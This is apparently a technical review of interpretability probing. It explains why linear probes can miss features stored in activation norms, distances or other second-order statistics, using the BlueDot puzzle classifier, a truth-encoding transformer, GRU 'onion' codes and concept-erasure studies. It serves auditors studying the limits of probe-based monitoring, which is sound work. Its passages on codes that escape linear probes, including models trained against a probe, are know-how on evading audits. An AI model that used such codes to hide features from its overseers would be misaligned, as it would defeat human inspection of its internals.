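1. If f(x) is in the family, so is the shifted function f(x + a), and so is (f(x + a) − f(x))/a. As a shrinks to zero, this approaches the derivative of f, which must also be in the family because a finite-dimensional space contains its limits. (Lee and Kondor first show that f is smooth enough to have a derivative.)
2. The function and its successive derivatives cannot all be independent, since the space has finite dimension. So f satisfies a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and its solutions are sums of terms of the form xᵏe^(μx), where μ may be complex. These include sines and cosines.
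3. Stretching the coordinate by a factor t turns e^(μx) into e^(tμx). Unless μ is zero, different values of t give infinitely many independent functions, which cannot fit in a finite-dimensional space. Only polynomials remain.

With several coordinates, a change of axes adds the missing terms. Replacing x₁ by x₁ + x₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², so a family that contains the square of a coordinate must also contain products of coordinates. Taking derivatives then adds every lower degree. Under these requirements, no family lies between the linear and the full quadratic, which rules out both partial quadratic probes in the table.

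Lee and Kondor checked the difference numerically on a target that was a quadratic function of 64 coordinates plus noise. They fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one that used only 50 products, then applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates. With its weights converted to the new coordinates, the full probe reproduced its original scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe was limited to the same 50 pairs of coordinate positions, and its R² fell to −18.3, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The test confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how much a sparse probe would lose if someone chose new products and retrained it in the new coordinates.

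### How far the theorem reaches

The argument for affine symmetry covers only the final readout, but auditors often probe the middle layers. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the symmetries there may be weaker, richer or only approximate. In a layer of ReLU neurons, for example, we can swap neurons or multiply their outputs by positive constants, then adjust the surrounding weights so that the network computes the same function. We generally can't rotate the outputs, because that would make some of them negative, and ReLU outputs are never negative. If a family of probes only has to be closed under swaps and rescalings, the squares of the individual coordinates are acceptable. The theorem therefore counts against partial quadratic probes only to the extent that we have reason to think the coordinates at that layer are arbitrary.

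Even at the final layer, closure applies only to the family of probes. Stretching an axis leaves the same set of polynomials available, but it can change which one training selects if training penalizes large weights, because that penalty depends on the coordinates.

Lee and Kondor limit the probe's power through their other requirement, finite dimension. Affine symmetry alone would not limit it, since the set of all continuous functions is also unchanged by every affine change of coordinates. But requiring finite dimension excludes Gaussian kernels and neural networks by definition, so their exclusion is not a result of the theorem.

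Neural-network probes pass the symmetry test. If we rotate, stretch or shift the activation, a network with one hidden layer can absorb the change into its first layer of weights without extra neurons. But networks of a fixed size fail the other requirement, that the probes form a linear space, because the sum of two such networks generally needs twice as many neurons. The low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor use in their language-model experiments fail for a similar reason. Each probe adds up a limited number of products of two weighted sums, and adding two probes together can exceed that limit.

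Finite dimension also doesn't guarantee that a probe is simple. A full quadratic probe on an activation with 5,120 coordinates has more than 13 million weights. When the coordinates have no special meaning, the theorem gives an auditor a good reason to prefer full quadratics to an arbitrary selection of squares and products. But it gives no reason to stop at degree 2, and it doesn't show that a polynomial is a better probe than a small neural network.

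### Kernels that cover every degree

No fixed degree is enough for every property, since parity on N + 1 features defeats all polynomials of degree N. A Gaussian kernel avoids choosing a degree. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two activations, and a kernel probe scores a new activation by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

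which is 1 when the activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how fast it falls.

To compare two classes, we can take the average similarity of each possible activation to the members of a class. The resulting function is the mean embedding of that class. The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If x and x′ are independent draws from one class and y and y′ are independent draws from the other, then

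MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

With a polynomial kernel, this measure has the same limits as a polynomial probe. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) covers the quadratic kernel (1 + x·x′)², where x·x′ is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates. If the means are equal, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, which is 8 for XOR and 0 for three-bit parity. *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* (2019) notes that for a polynomial kernel of degree d, the MMD is zero exactly when the first d moments agree. Quirke and Belrose's theorem gives the same condition for polynomial probes.

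The Gaussian kernel has no such limit. It is characteristic, which means that two different distributions never have the same mean embedding, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains in its review of the field. With a single coordinate and σ = 1, the kernel expands to

e^(−x²/2) e^(−x′²/2) (1 + xx′ + (xx′)²/2! + (xx′)³/3! + …).

*Feature Selection for Discovering Distributional Treatment Effect Modifiers* (2022) explains that, roughly speaking, the embedding contains all the moments because every power of x appears in it. For three-bit parity with σ = 1, MMD² is about 0.32 instead of 0.

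If the MMD is nonzero, some function in the kernel's space has a different average in each class. By the theorem about class means, a logistic probe given that function's output can beat the best constant guess. A Gaussian kernel probe with unlimited data and the right weights can therefore detect any property whose classes have different distributions.

The guarantee distinguishes only between zero and nonzero, and a nonzero difference can be extremely small. In the expansion above, the nth power carries a factor of 1/n!, so the kernel gives little weight to high-order terms unless the coordinates are large compared with its width. For parity on k features with σ = 1,

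MMD² = 4 × ((1 − e⁻²)/2)ᵏ,

which is about 0.0009 for 10 features and 0.0000002 for 20. Two samples from the same distribution also differ slightly by chance, so a test has to ignore differences below some threshold. For any given difference, a large enough sample brings the threshold below it, which is why *Compress Then Test* (2023) adds the condition "given sufficiently large samples" when it describes the power of these tests. But no single sample size is large enough for every possible difference. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (2025) points to the underlying difficulty, which is that distributions in high dimensions can differ in far too many ways for a test to be good at detecting all of them.

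With many dimensions, a Gaussian-kernel MMD test may compare little more than means and covariances. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions, as the sample size and the number of dimensions p grow together, the test can detect differences only in the first two moments if the sample grows more slowly than p^1.5. If the sample grows more slowly than p^3.5, the test can detect differences only in the first four. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, p^1.5 is about 260,000. This isn't an exact cutoff, because the result concerns growth rates, but it suggests that with much smaller samples, a Gaussian-kernel test may miss the same higher-order differences as a quadratic probe.

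## Networks known to store a feature in distance or length

Researchers have analyzed several small networks that store a feature in a distance or a length, and have traced how later computation reads it. Learning to use such a code is easier for a network than finding it is for an auditor, because training adjusts the layers that write the code together with the layers that read it, while the auditor has only a limited number of labelled activations.

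### How a layer can read a length

A layer's weighted sums have the same limits as a linear probe, so the layer can respond to length only through its nonlinear parts. Just as two ReLU neurons can compute |h|, a larger set can estimate distance in a plane. For example, four neurons can point up, down, left and right. Each outputs how far a point lies in its own direction, or zero if the point lies the other way, so their outputs add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. For a point at distance r from the origin, this total is between r and 1.41r, depending on the direction. With eight evenly spaced neurons, it is between 2.41r and 2.61r. Direction then changes the total by at most about 8%, so the points where the total equals a given threshold form a shape close to a circle.

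Gated layers multiply two weighted sums, a and b, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Many language models use the function aσ(a), with the same σ as in a logistic probe. Two such neurons can compute an exact product:

aσ(a) × b + (−a)σ(−a) × (−b) = ab(σ(a) + σ(−a)) = ab,

because σ(a) and σ(−a) always add up to 1. XOR requires exactly this kind of product. If a and b are the same sum, the result is a square, and adding the squares along perpendicular axes gives the squared norm.

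Normalisation can also make length readable by a linear probe. Most transformers, the type of network behind current language models, rescale an activation to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. If all the coordinates grow or shrink in proportion, rescaling destroys the information in the length, since (1, 2) and (2, 4) become the same vector. But if one coordinate stays fixed while the others grow, rescaling shrinks the fixed one. For example, scaling (1, r) to unit length turns its first coordinate into 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.71 when r is 1 and 0.32 when r is 3 or −3. A linear probe on that coordinate can then detect the size of r regardless of its sign.

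Some evidence suggests that length matters in transformers with this kind of normalisation. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to an activation's direction with changes to its length that moved it equally far. Changing the direction impaired one function more, and changing the length impaired another more. This suggests that direction and length play partly different roles, but not that the models store any particular feature as a length.

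### The BlueDot puzzle

One network that does store a feature this way comes from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition. The organisers trained a small classifier to detect eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or is phrased as a question. They told entrants that at one layer, seven of the features had a direction and the eighth did not. Entrants had to find the eighth feature, explain its geometry and then train a model with an even stranger code. (The models they trained belong with the question of what training can hide.)

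In the classifier, a frozen sentence encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer ReLU network uses them to make eight yes-or-no predictions. The layer in question has 64 neurons.

One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe for every feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of about 0.995 or higher. For "country", which records whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural-network probe had an AUC of 0.987.

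The same solver then tested possible explanations, starting with the easiest to test, which was that country was a logical combination of two other features. Across all 21 pairs, the best match with AND, OR or XOR was 51.2%. The norm of the activation did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tended to have shorter activations. A quadratic probe on the eight directions in which the activations varied most reached 0.973.

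The weights of that quadratic probe form a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors give the axes along which the score curves. The score curved more than three times as strongly along one axis as along any other, and that axis was close to the direction of the linear probe for food (cosine similarity 0.87). So the solver tried the food direction alone, and the squared projection onto it predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of the projection indicates food, and a value close to zero indicates a country. The two labels were nearly independent, with between 365 and 386 texts in each of the four combinations.

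Mentioning a country moves a text towards the middle of the food axis, which is down for texts about food and up for the rest, so the differences cancel between the two subgroups. Another solver undid the cancellation by multiplying a projection by the sign of food, which raised a linear probe's accuracy on country from 43% to 93%. An auditor who had trained separate linear probes on texts with and without food should have found the feature without any quadratic terms.

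### One axis or a plane?

Another solver described the code as a dartboard. The solver's probe compressed the 64 numbers into a few weighted sums and then classified the result with a small neural network. It was 97.3% accurate with two sums, about the same as a probe on all 64 neurons, and 94.7% accurate with one. In the plane defined by the two sums, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie farther out. The direction from the centre predicted food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy but country with only 46%.

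The food-axis account shows that country is readable from the axis, but not that the classifier reads it there. The dartboard's author also edited the activations and observed the classifier's output:

- Moving texts inwards in the plane, with their direction and the other 62 dimensions unchanged, flipped the prediction from "no country" to "country" 82.1% of the time.
- Moving texts outwards flipped it the other way 99.2% of the time. The edits changed the other seven predictions in only about 1% of cases.
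- Giving every text the same average position in the plane reduced accuracy on country to 50.1%. The other features lost at most about two percentage points, so the classifier had no usable copy of country elsewhere in the layer.

The two accounts give the same answer for most real texts. Food splits the dartboard into left and right, so texts without a country lie far to one side or the other, and their horizontal position is almost enough to identify them. The accounts differ on points that are near the centre horizontally but far from it vertically, which only the food-axis rule counts as a country. When the solver placed activations all over the plane, the classifier predicted a country only inside an ellipse around the centre, which favours the dartboard rule. The food axis is still a good approximation to this two-coordinate rule, and it has some causal support, since the solver who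 used the sign of food also flipped the classifier's output by editing one coordinate.

The linear form of country disappears for only one layer. Linear probes classified country with 99% accuracy at the layer before, 43% at this one and 96% at the next. The dartboard analysis traced the loss to the ReLU step. Just before that step, a linear probe could read country from 53 of the 64 neurons with 98.1% accuracy, but those neurons were negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU set them to zero. The distance code was already present before the ReLU and survived it. In the next layer, the 16 neurons that matter most for country each respond more strongly the farther a point lies beyond a particular line in the plane. These lines face outwards in different directions, so the sum of the neurons' outputs approximates distance, much as in the example with eight neurons.

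BlueDot built this model for the puzzle and introduced it as an exception to how most networks represent features. The dartboard's author suspected that the organisers had trained the model against a linear probe. The model proves that a small network can store a feature in distance and use it accurately, but it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces networks that do this.

### A transformer in which true statements cancel out

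In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learned a length code through ordinary training. They wanted to explain why language models often have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They trained the model on four-token sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct, and in the rest, both are random.

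A model that detects a wrong first attribute should therefore rely less on its memory when it predicts the second. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true lowers the expected loss by the binary entropy of ρ. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

The simplest version of the model is a transformer with one layer. At each token, it adds the token's own vector to an average of vectors computed from all the tokens so far, then scales the result to unit length. Every token z has an input direction e(z) and an output direction u(z), and all these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Let g(x) be the correct attribute of subject x, and let g⁻¹(y) be the subject for which attribute y is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues observed that training leads to roughly this transformation:

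- subject x → −α₁e(x) + β₁u(g(x))
- attribute y → α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂u(y)

All four coefficients are positive. The subject contributes a prediction of its correct attribute, and the attribute contributes a negative copy of itself. Adding the two gives

ζ = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y).

If the statement is true, then g⁻¹(y) = x and g(x) = y, so the terms partly cancel, and the squared norm of ζ is smaller than for a false statement by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

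When all coefficients equal 1, the terms for a true statement cancel completely, so ζ = −e(x) + e(x) + u(y) − u(y) = 0. For a false statement, the four terms are mutually perpendicular, so the squared norm is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The formula gives the same difference, 2 + 2 = 4.

At the attribute token, the activation before normalisation is e(y) + p + ½ζ. The vector p marks the token's position and is the same for every sequence, and the factor of ½ comes from averaging over two tokens. (The layer also transforms the position vectors, but their contributions cancel when the coefficients are equal.) The squared norm is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a true statement and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. Normalisation then changes the coordinate along p from 1 in both cases to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. This is the (1, r) example again, with p as the fixed coordinate,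 and a linear probe with a cut at 0.64 classifies every statement correctly. (The proof in the paper omits the ½ when it computes these norms, which would make the second one √6. The classes separate either way.)

Without normalisation, no linear separator between true and false statements exists at the attribute token. Each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. Swapping the attributes of two facts, such as France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, gives two false statements with the same parts, so the activations of the true pair and the false pair have the same sum. Any linear score must also have the same total over each pair, so it can't be above a threshold for both true statements and below it for both false ones.

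Every subject and every attribute appears equally often in true and false statements, so the two classes have equal means before normalisation. By the theorem about class means, a linear probe applied before normalisation can't separate the classes, or even achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess.

The model also uses the difference in length directly. Dividing by a smaller norm enlarges the scores for the next token, which makes the prediction more confident. The correct attribute of the second subject gets the highest score after a true statement, but ties with the correct attribute of the first subject after a false one.

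Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a less restricted version with learned token vectors and learned attention, using 512 subjects, 256 dimensions and ρ = 0.99. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Even then, classifiers succeeded only after normalisation, and before it they did no better than always guessing the more common class. The model learned this code from next-token prediction alone, without any penalty on linear probes' success.

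Evidence from larger models is weaker. Small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on simple English facts, showed the same delay between memorising facts and separating true from false. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy at every middle and late layer. But in Pythia-6.9B, where a linear signal for truth emerges gradually over many layers, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation. They suggest that other mechanisms are probably involved.

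### Onion layers in recurrent networks

An earlier counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis came from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation, the state, at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. By the end of the input, the state has to hold every token and its position. Even the smallest networks, with 48 numbers in the state, repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

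At each step, a GRU computes

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate,

where the candidate depends on the current token and the old state, and the gate z is a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. In a network with 1,024 coordinates, the gates closed sharply at different times, which left a separate group of coordinates for each position. In a network with 64, all the gates closed gradually together. Each new token therefore entered the same coordinates at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off layers. The largest component determines the first output. The network feeds that output back in and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the second token as the largest component.

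A toy example with a single number shows why this is hard for a linear probe. Let each token be +1 or −1 with equal odds, and store each position at a tenth of the scale of the previous one. The sequence +1, −1, +1 is then stored as 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. The sign of 0.91 gives the first token. Subtracting that token, +1, leaves −0.09, whose sign gives the second, and so on.

A probe that reads the second token directly has to separate classes that alternate along the line. The state is near −0.9 or 1.1 when the token is +1, and near −1.1 or 0.9 when it is −1. The class means differ by 0.2, so the token is not a second-order feature and a linear probe can get some signal. That signal fades quickly with position. The state's AUC for the token at position j is ½ + ½ʲ, which is 0.75 for the second token and about 0.502 for the ninth. Separating the classes completely takes 2ʲ − 1 cuts, or 511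 for the ninth token, while peeling needs only one cut per token. A polynomial in the state would need a degree of at least 2ʲ − 1.

Csordás and colleagues tested three possible codes by editing the state and checking whether the network then repeated the intended new sequence. To test for a linear code, they searched for a rotation of the state that gave every position its own coordinates, then copied one position's coordinates from the state of another sequence. They also tried giving coordinates to pairs of neighbouring tokens. To test for an onion, they replaced the token at position j by adding

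s(j) × (vector for the new token − vector for the old token).

They learned the token vectors and the scale s(j), which combines an exponential decay with a linear drift and can differ between coordinates. The table shows the fraction of edits that worked.

| Size of state | Separate coordinates for each position | Separate coordinates for each pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
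| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit works in networks of every size, including large ones that clearly have linear codes. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the edit can use a gradual decay to approximate gates that close one after another. So a successful onion edit doesn't rule out a linear code, and the case for a purely magnitude-based code at the two smallest sizes also depends on both linear edits failing there. As a control, fixing the decay and drift at 1 reduced the onion edit's success at size 64 from 87% to 21%.

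A linear probe trained to predict the whole sequence from the state of the 64-number networks failed, and so did a neural-network probe that predicted all the tokens at once. A probe designed to decode one token at a time, removing each before decoding the next, was about 98% accurate. An auditor who had switched from a linear probe to the all-at-once neural network would still have reported a null result.

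Csordás and colleagues explain the onion by a shortage of dimensions. Giving each combination of token and position its own direction would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions, far more than the 64 available, whereas an onion needs only 30. But that can't be the whole explanation, because networks of the same size solved the task with a linear code when their decoder did not receive its own previous output. The feedback that makes peeling possible seems to be needed for an onion as well.

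Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) modified this account in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied a 128-unit LSTM, a recurrent network related to the GRU but with two state vectors, that repeats English words sound by sound. They measured each sound's contribution as the change in the network's state when it reads that sound. The contributions shrank through the word, as in an onion, but the same sound's contributions also pointed in increasingly different directions as its positions got farther apart.

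Momeni and colleagues propose a spiral, in which each later position shrinks the contribution and rotates it by a further fixed angle in each of many planes. Edits that included the rotation changed the network's output as intended more often than onion edits or edits to separate subspaces, and a control showed that the extra parameters did not explain the advantage. Because the rotation gives different positions partly different directions, a spiral should be easier for a linear probe to read than a pure onion, which only shrinks the contribution. They also found the same shrinking in recordings from the human auditory cortex, where the change in response from one sound to the next gets smaller through a word.

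### What the cases have in common

All of these networks are small. The puzzle's code occupies a 64-neuron layer, the truth model has a single layer, and the pure onions appear only in states of 48 or 64 numbers. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may face similar pressure to use magnitude, because they have to represent a huge number of features in comparatively few dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) weakens that argument by proving that the number of features a layer can store in linearly readable form can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. We can't conclude much about a 64-neuron network from a growth rate, but this one suggests that a wide network can store a great many features without using magnitude.

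In each case, something also makes a length or distance code convenient or necessary. The truth model normalises its activations right after computing them, the GRUs feed their outputs back in, and the puzzle's designers wanted a nonlinear feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the GRU work as the only example of an onion in its table of findings for and against linear representation. The counterexamples it lists from language models are mostly circles and spirals, such as a circle for the days of the week. A linear probe can often read something from those because different values lie in different directions.

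A feature can also look nonlinear because of how the researcher labels it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Othello board games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Colour is an XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so a direction for ownership points towards black on one player's turns and towards white on the other's. The puzzle has the same structure, with food in place of the turn.

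The hidden feature is often linearly readable nearby. Linear probes can read country one layer before and one layer after the layer where they fail, and they can read truth as soon as the model normalises the activation. Running linear probes at every layer, both before and after normalisation, would have found both features. The onion is harder to detect this way because only the largest remaining token is easy to read at any moment, and the others emerge one by one as the network produces its output.

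## How much second-order information language models carry

The evidence on how often language models store features in activation norms or other second-order statistics is indirect. An activation's norm alone predicts almost nothing about the concepts researchers have tested. But after researchers erase the differences between class means, neural networks can often still recover a good deal of information about the class from what remains. Neither result directly measures how much a linear probe would miss.

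### Probing the norm alone

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of four datasets, they trained one probe on the raw activation, one on the activation rescaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over the seven models.

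| Dataset | Property | Raw activation | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| IMDB | sentiment | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |
| CivilComments | toxicity | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |

Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%.

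The match between the raw and unit-length probes shows that the linear signal doesn't depend on activation length. This isn't evidence against a pure length code, because a linear probe on the raw activations couldn't have detected one. The norm-only probe can detect a length code, but only if the property makes activations longer or shorter on average. It would miss a property that lengthens activations on one topic and shortens them on another, as well as any second-order feature that leaves the norm unchanged, such as XOR or a difference in variance that cancels between two axes.

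The properties that Aparin and Gaintseva tested are also unlikely to show a length code, because their class means differ strongly. Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity are standard examples of concepts with a linear direction, and they were chosen for a study of steering that pushed activations along the difference between two class means. A harder test would start from properties on which linear probes fail.

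In at least one model, the norm varies enough to carry a lot of information. In Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation of the norm at the last token of a prompt is about 53% of its mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other six models. The norm-only probes on Gemma still scored only 46.6% to 51.7%. (The small spread in the other models doesn't rule out a length code. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, a difference of about 5% in typical norm was enough to separate the classes well.)

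Changing the norm does affect a model's output. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations very strongly, the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text, and their perplexity rose to about 152 times its normal value. Increasing the norm of the steered activations by 20% reduced this to about 84 times, while the success of the steering changed by only 1.4 percentage points. The models barely worked in either case, but the result suggests that the norm can affect fluency without carrying much information about the concept.

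### The sign and size of each coordinate

Magnitude can also mean the size of each coordinate rather than the length of the whole activation. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, replaced every number in a model's final activation with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and then used the output layer to predict the next token. Across four models, this preserved 56% to 94% of top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the five most likely. Shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced top-5 accuracy to zero. Using only the 800 largest coordinates worked at least as well as using all of them.

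Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the signs carry content and the magnitudes carry confidence, meaning how strongly each coordinate contributes to the output. This is evidence against one kind of second-order code, in which a coordinate is −1 or +1 when a property holds and 0 when it doesn't. Such a code holds its information entirely in the magnitude, so a model that relied heavily on it at the last layer should lose much more performance when the magnitudes are removed.

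XOR is different because its two features are already −1 or +1, so the replacement doesn't change them. Nalagatla and colleagues also found that the signs of two coordinates share less than 0.006 bits of information on average. This doesn't rule out XOR either, because its two features depend on each other only within each class.

A more direct test compared logistic regression with a small neural network on 175 categories of words, such as animals, emotions and professions. The neural network did no better on average. But logistic regression already had an average AUC above 0.996, even with 100 training examples per category, so a nonlinear probe had almost no room to improve on it.

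### Erasing the means and probing the rest

A strong linear signal can mask a nonlinear one, since a neural network will use whichever is easier. Researchers can avoid this by first applying LEACE, which makes the class means equal. Anything a neural network then recovers must come from some other difference between the classes.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, took this approach in 119 settings. Of these, 39 combined 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three properties: whether an answer is sycophantic (agrees with the user's stated views), the gender of the person in a biography, and whether a response is safe. The other 80 used photographs of faces. Their strongest method removes information in three stages:

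1. LEACE equalizes the class means.
2. A projection deletes the two directions along which the variances of the two classes differ most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the difference between the class covariances.
3. A loop trains a neural-network probe, moves each activation a small step to weaken the probe's signal, and periodically trains a new probe on the result. To protect other information, each step stays within the directions in which nearby unedited activations vary.

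After each stage, they trained a new neural network on the edited activations and measured its accuracy on held-out examples. The table gives averages over the 13 language models.

| Property | Always guessing the more common class | After LEACE | After also deleting two covariance directions | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
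| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

After LEACE, the neural network was still 18.6 percentage points better than guessing, averaged over the three properties. Deleting the two covariance directions reduced this margin to 8.9 points, so those directions account for about half of it. The share was 98% for sycophancy, 48% for safety and 27% for gender.

The results for sycophancy are the most striking. In Mistral 7B, the neural network was still 92.0% accurate after LEACE, and deleting two more directions reduced its accuracy to 55.1%, the same as always guessing the more common class. LEACE left the neural network better than guessing in nine of the 13 models, so it does not support Avitan and colleagues' description of sycophancy as already solved by linear erasure. Their description is roughly true of the older method, which repeatedly trains linear probes and projects away the directions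 they find.

In the photographs, LEACE left an average of 6.4 points across 40 attributes, and deleting the two leading covariance directions reduced this only to 5.1. Most of the remaining signal seems to lie outside those two directions.

These stages separate information by order only roughly. The second stage can overstate the second-order part, because deleting a direction removes everything in it, including any third-order or higher-order differences. It can also understate the second-order part, because the class covariances may differ along many more than two directions. Avitan and colleagues found that deleting a third direction didn't help and began to damage other information, but they had only 7,200 training examples for activations with up to 5,376 dimensions. With so few examples, small differences in covariance are hard to distinguish from noise.

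Leftover differences in class means probably don't explain the neural network's success. LEACE is fitted on the same examples used to train the probe, so the class means are exactly equal on those examples.

The probe's failures are less trustworthy. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, the neural network scored 53.9% after LEACE, the same as guessing, but 60.6% after the covariance step. Deleting directions can't add information, so the first probe, which trained for at most 200 steps, must have missed information that was there. The full method's near-perfect scores also somewhat overstate its success, because Avitan and colleagues report the step of the loop at which the probe came closest to guessing, and the probe may just have trained badly at that step. They acknowledge that their results don't guarantee that the property is unrecoverable.

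### Matching the whole distribution

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to make the two classes indistinguishable in every respect. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes, measured with a mixture of Gaussian kernels of different widths. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

The method worked better when applied after LEACE, because a strong linear signal was hard to remove with the kernel objective alone. On BERT's activations for biographies, a neural network predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced this to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for guessing, and reduced accuracy on the person's occupation from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced gender accuracy to 54.1%, but occupation accuracy also fell.

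LEOPARD had to delete hundreds of directions, whereas LEACE deletes only one for a two-class property and lowered accuracy on profession far less in its own test on BERT. Much of LEOPARD's loss may come from its restriction to projections, which can't remove a trace of gender without deleting the whole direction that contains it. Avitan and colleagues reduced gender prediction to the level of guessing with an average loss of only 1.4 points on profession, so LEOPARD's result doesn't necessarily mean that nonlinear traces of gender are spread widely through the activation.

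The two tests also differ in difficulty. Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies for training, while Avitan and colleagues had 7,200 examples and trained their probe only briefly. A better-trained probe might have found more after the MANCE loop. Some loss on occupation is unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated.

### What a linear property leaves behind

A property that a linear probe can read perfectly may still leave a trace after LEACE, so the 18.6 points that remain don't necessarily measure how much information linear probes miss.

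Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 for violent requests, another is 1 for fraudulent requests, and each is otherwise 0. Half of all requests are harmless, and the rest are split evenly between the two kinds. The sum of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. LEACE removes this sum but leaves the difference between the coordinates unchanged. The difference is +1 for violent requests, −1 for fraudulent ones and 0 for harmless ones, which makes it a second-order feature. A neural network can therefore still identify harmful requests perfectly from the edited activations, but a linear probe no longer can.

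The difference in variance existed before the LEACE edit, but it was redundant, because a linear probe on the original activations would have detected the property just as well. LEACE removed the linearly readable information and left the difference in variance, which is harder to read.

The example also suggests why two covariance directions might be enough for one property but not for another. Two kinds of harmful request leave a trace in one direction, while ten kinds, each with its own coordinate, would leave traces in nine. A label such as "unsafe" covers many topics, so its trace may be spread over many directions even if each topic is encoded linearly. This could explain the results on safety, and it would mean that information about safety can survive LEACE even if nobody hid it.

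A good gender eraser should preserve information about profession, which predicts gender. A neural network can therefore often guess someone's gender by working out their profession from the edited activations. LEACE can also leave differences in means within professions, as it did within diagnoses in the chest X-rays. A neural network can combine these differences with profession to predict gender, even if neither was a nonlinear code for gender in the original activations.

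A stronger probe's accuracy after LEACE measures how well linear erasure protects against that probe, which is what LEACE's developers need to know. It doesn't show how often a linear probe would have failed. To learn that, we need to find a property that linear probes can't read well from the original activations, then test whether other probes can.

### A property that is readable in some models only

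In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tested how well linear probes detect when a language model's prediction of the next token is worse than its confidence suggests. The probes did this well in some models and poorly in others. Carmichael fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on each token from the highest probability the model gave to any token and the norm of the activation. A token counts as positive if its actual loss was higher than predicted.

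The score is the rank correlation between a linear probe's output and the loss, after controlling for confidence and the norm. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average, so much of what an uncontrolled probe finds is confidence that can already be read from the model's output.

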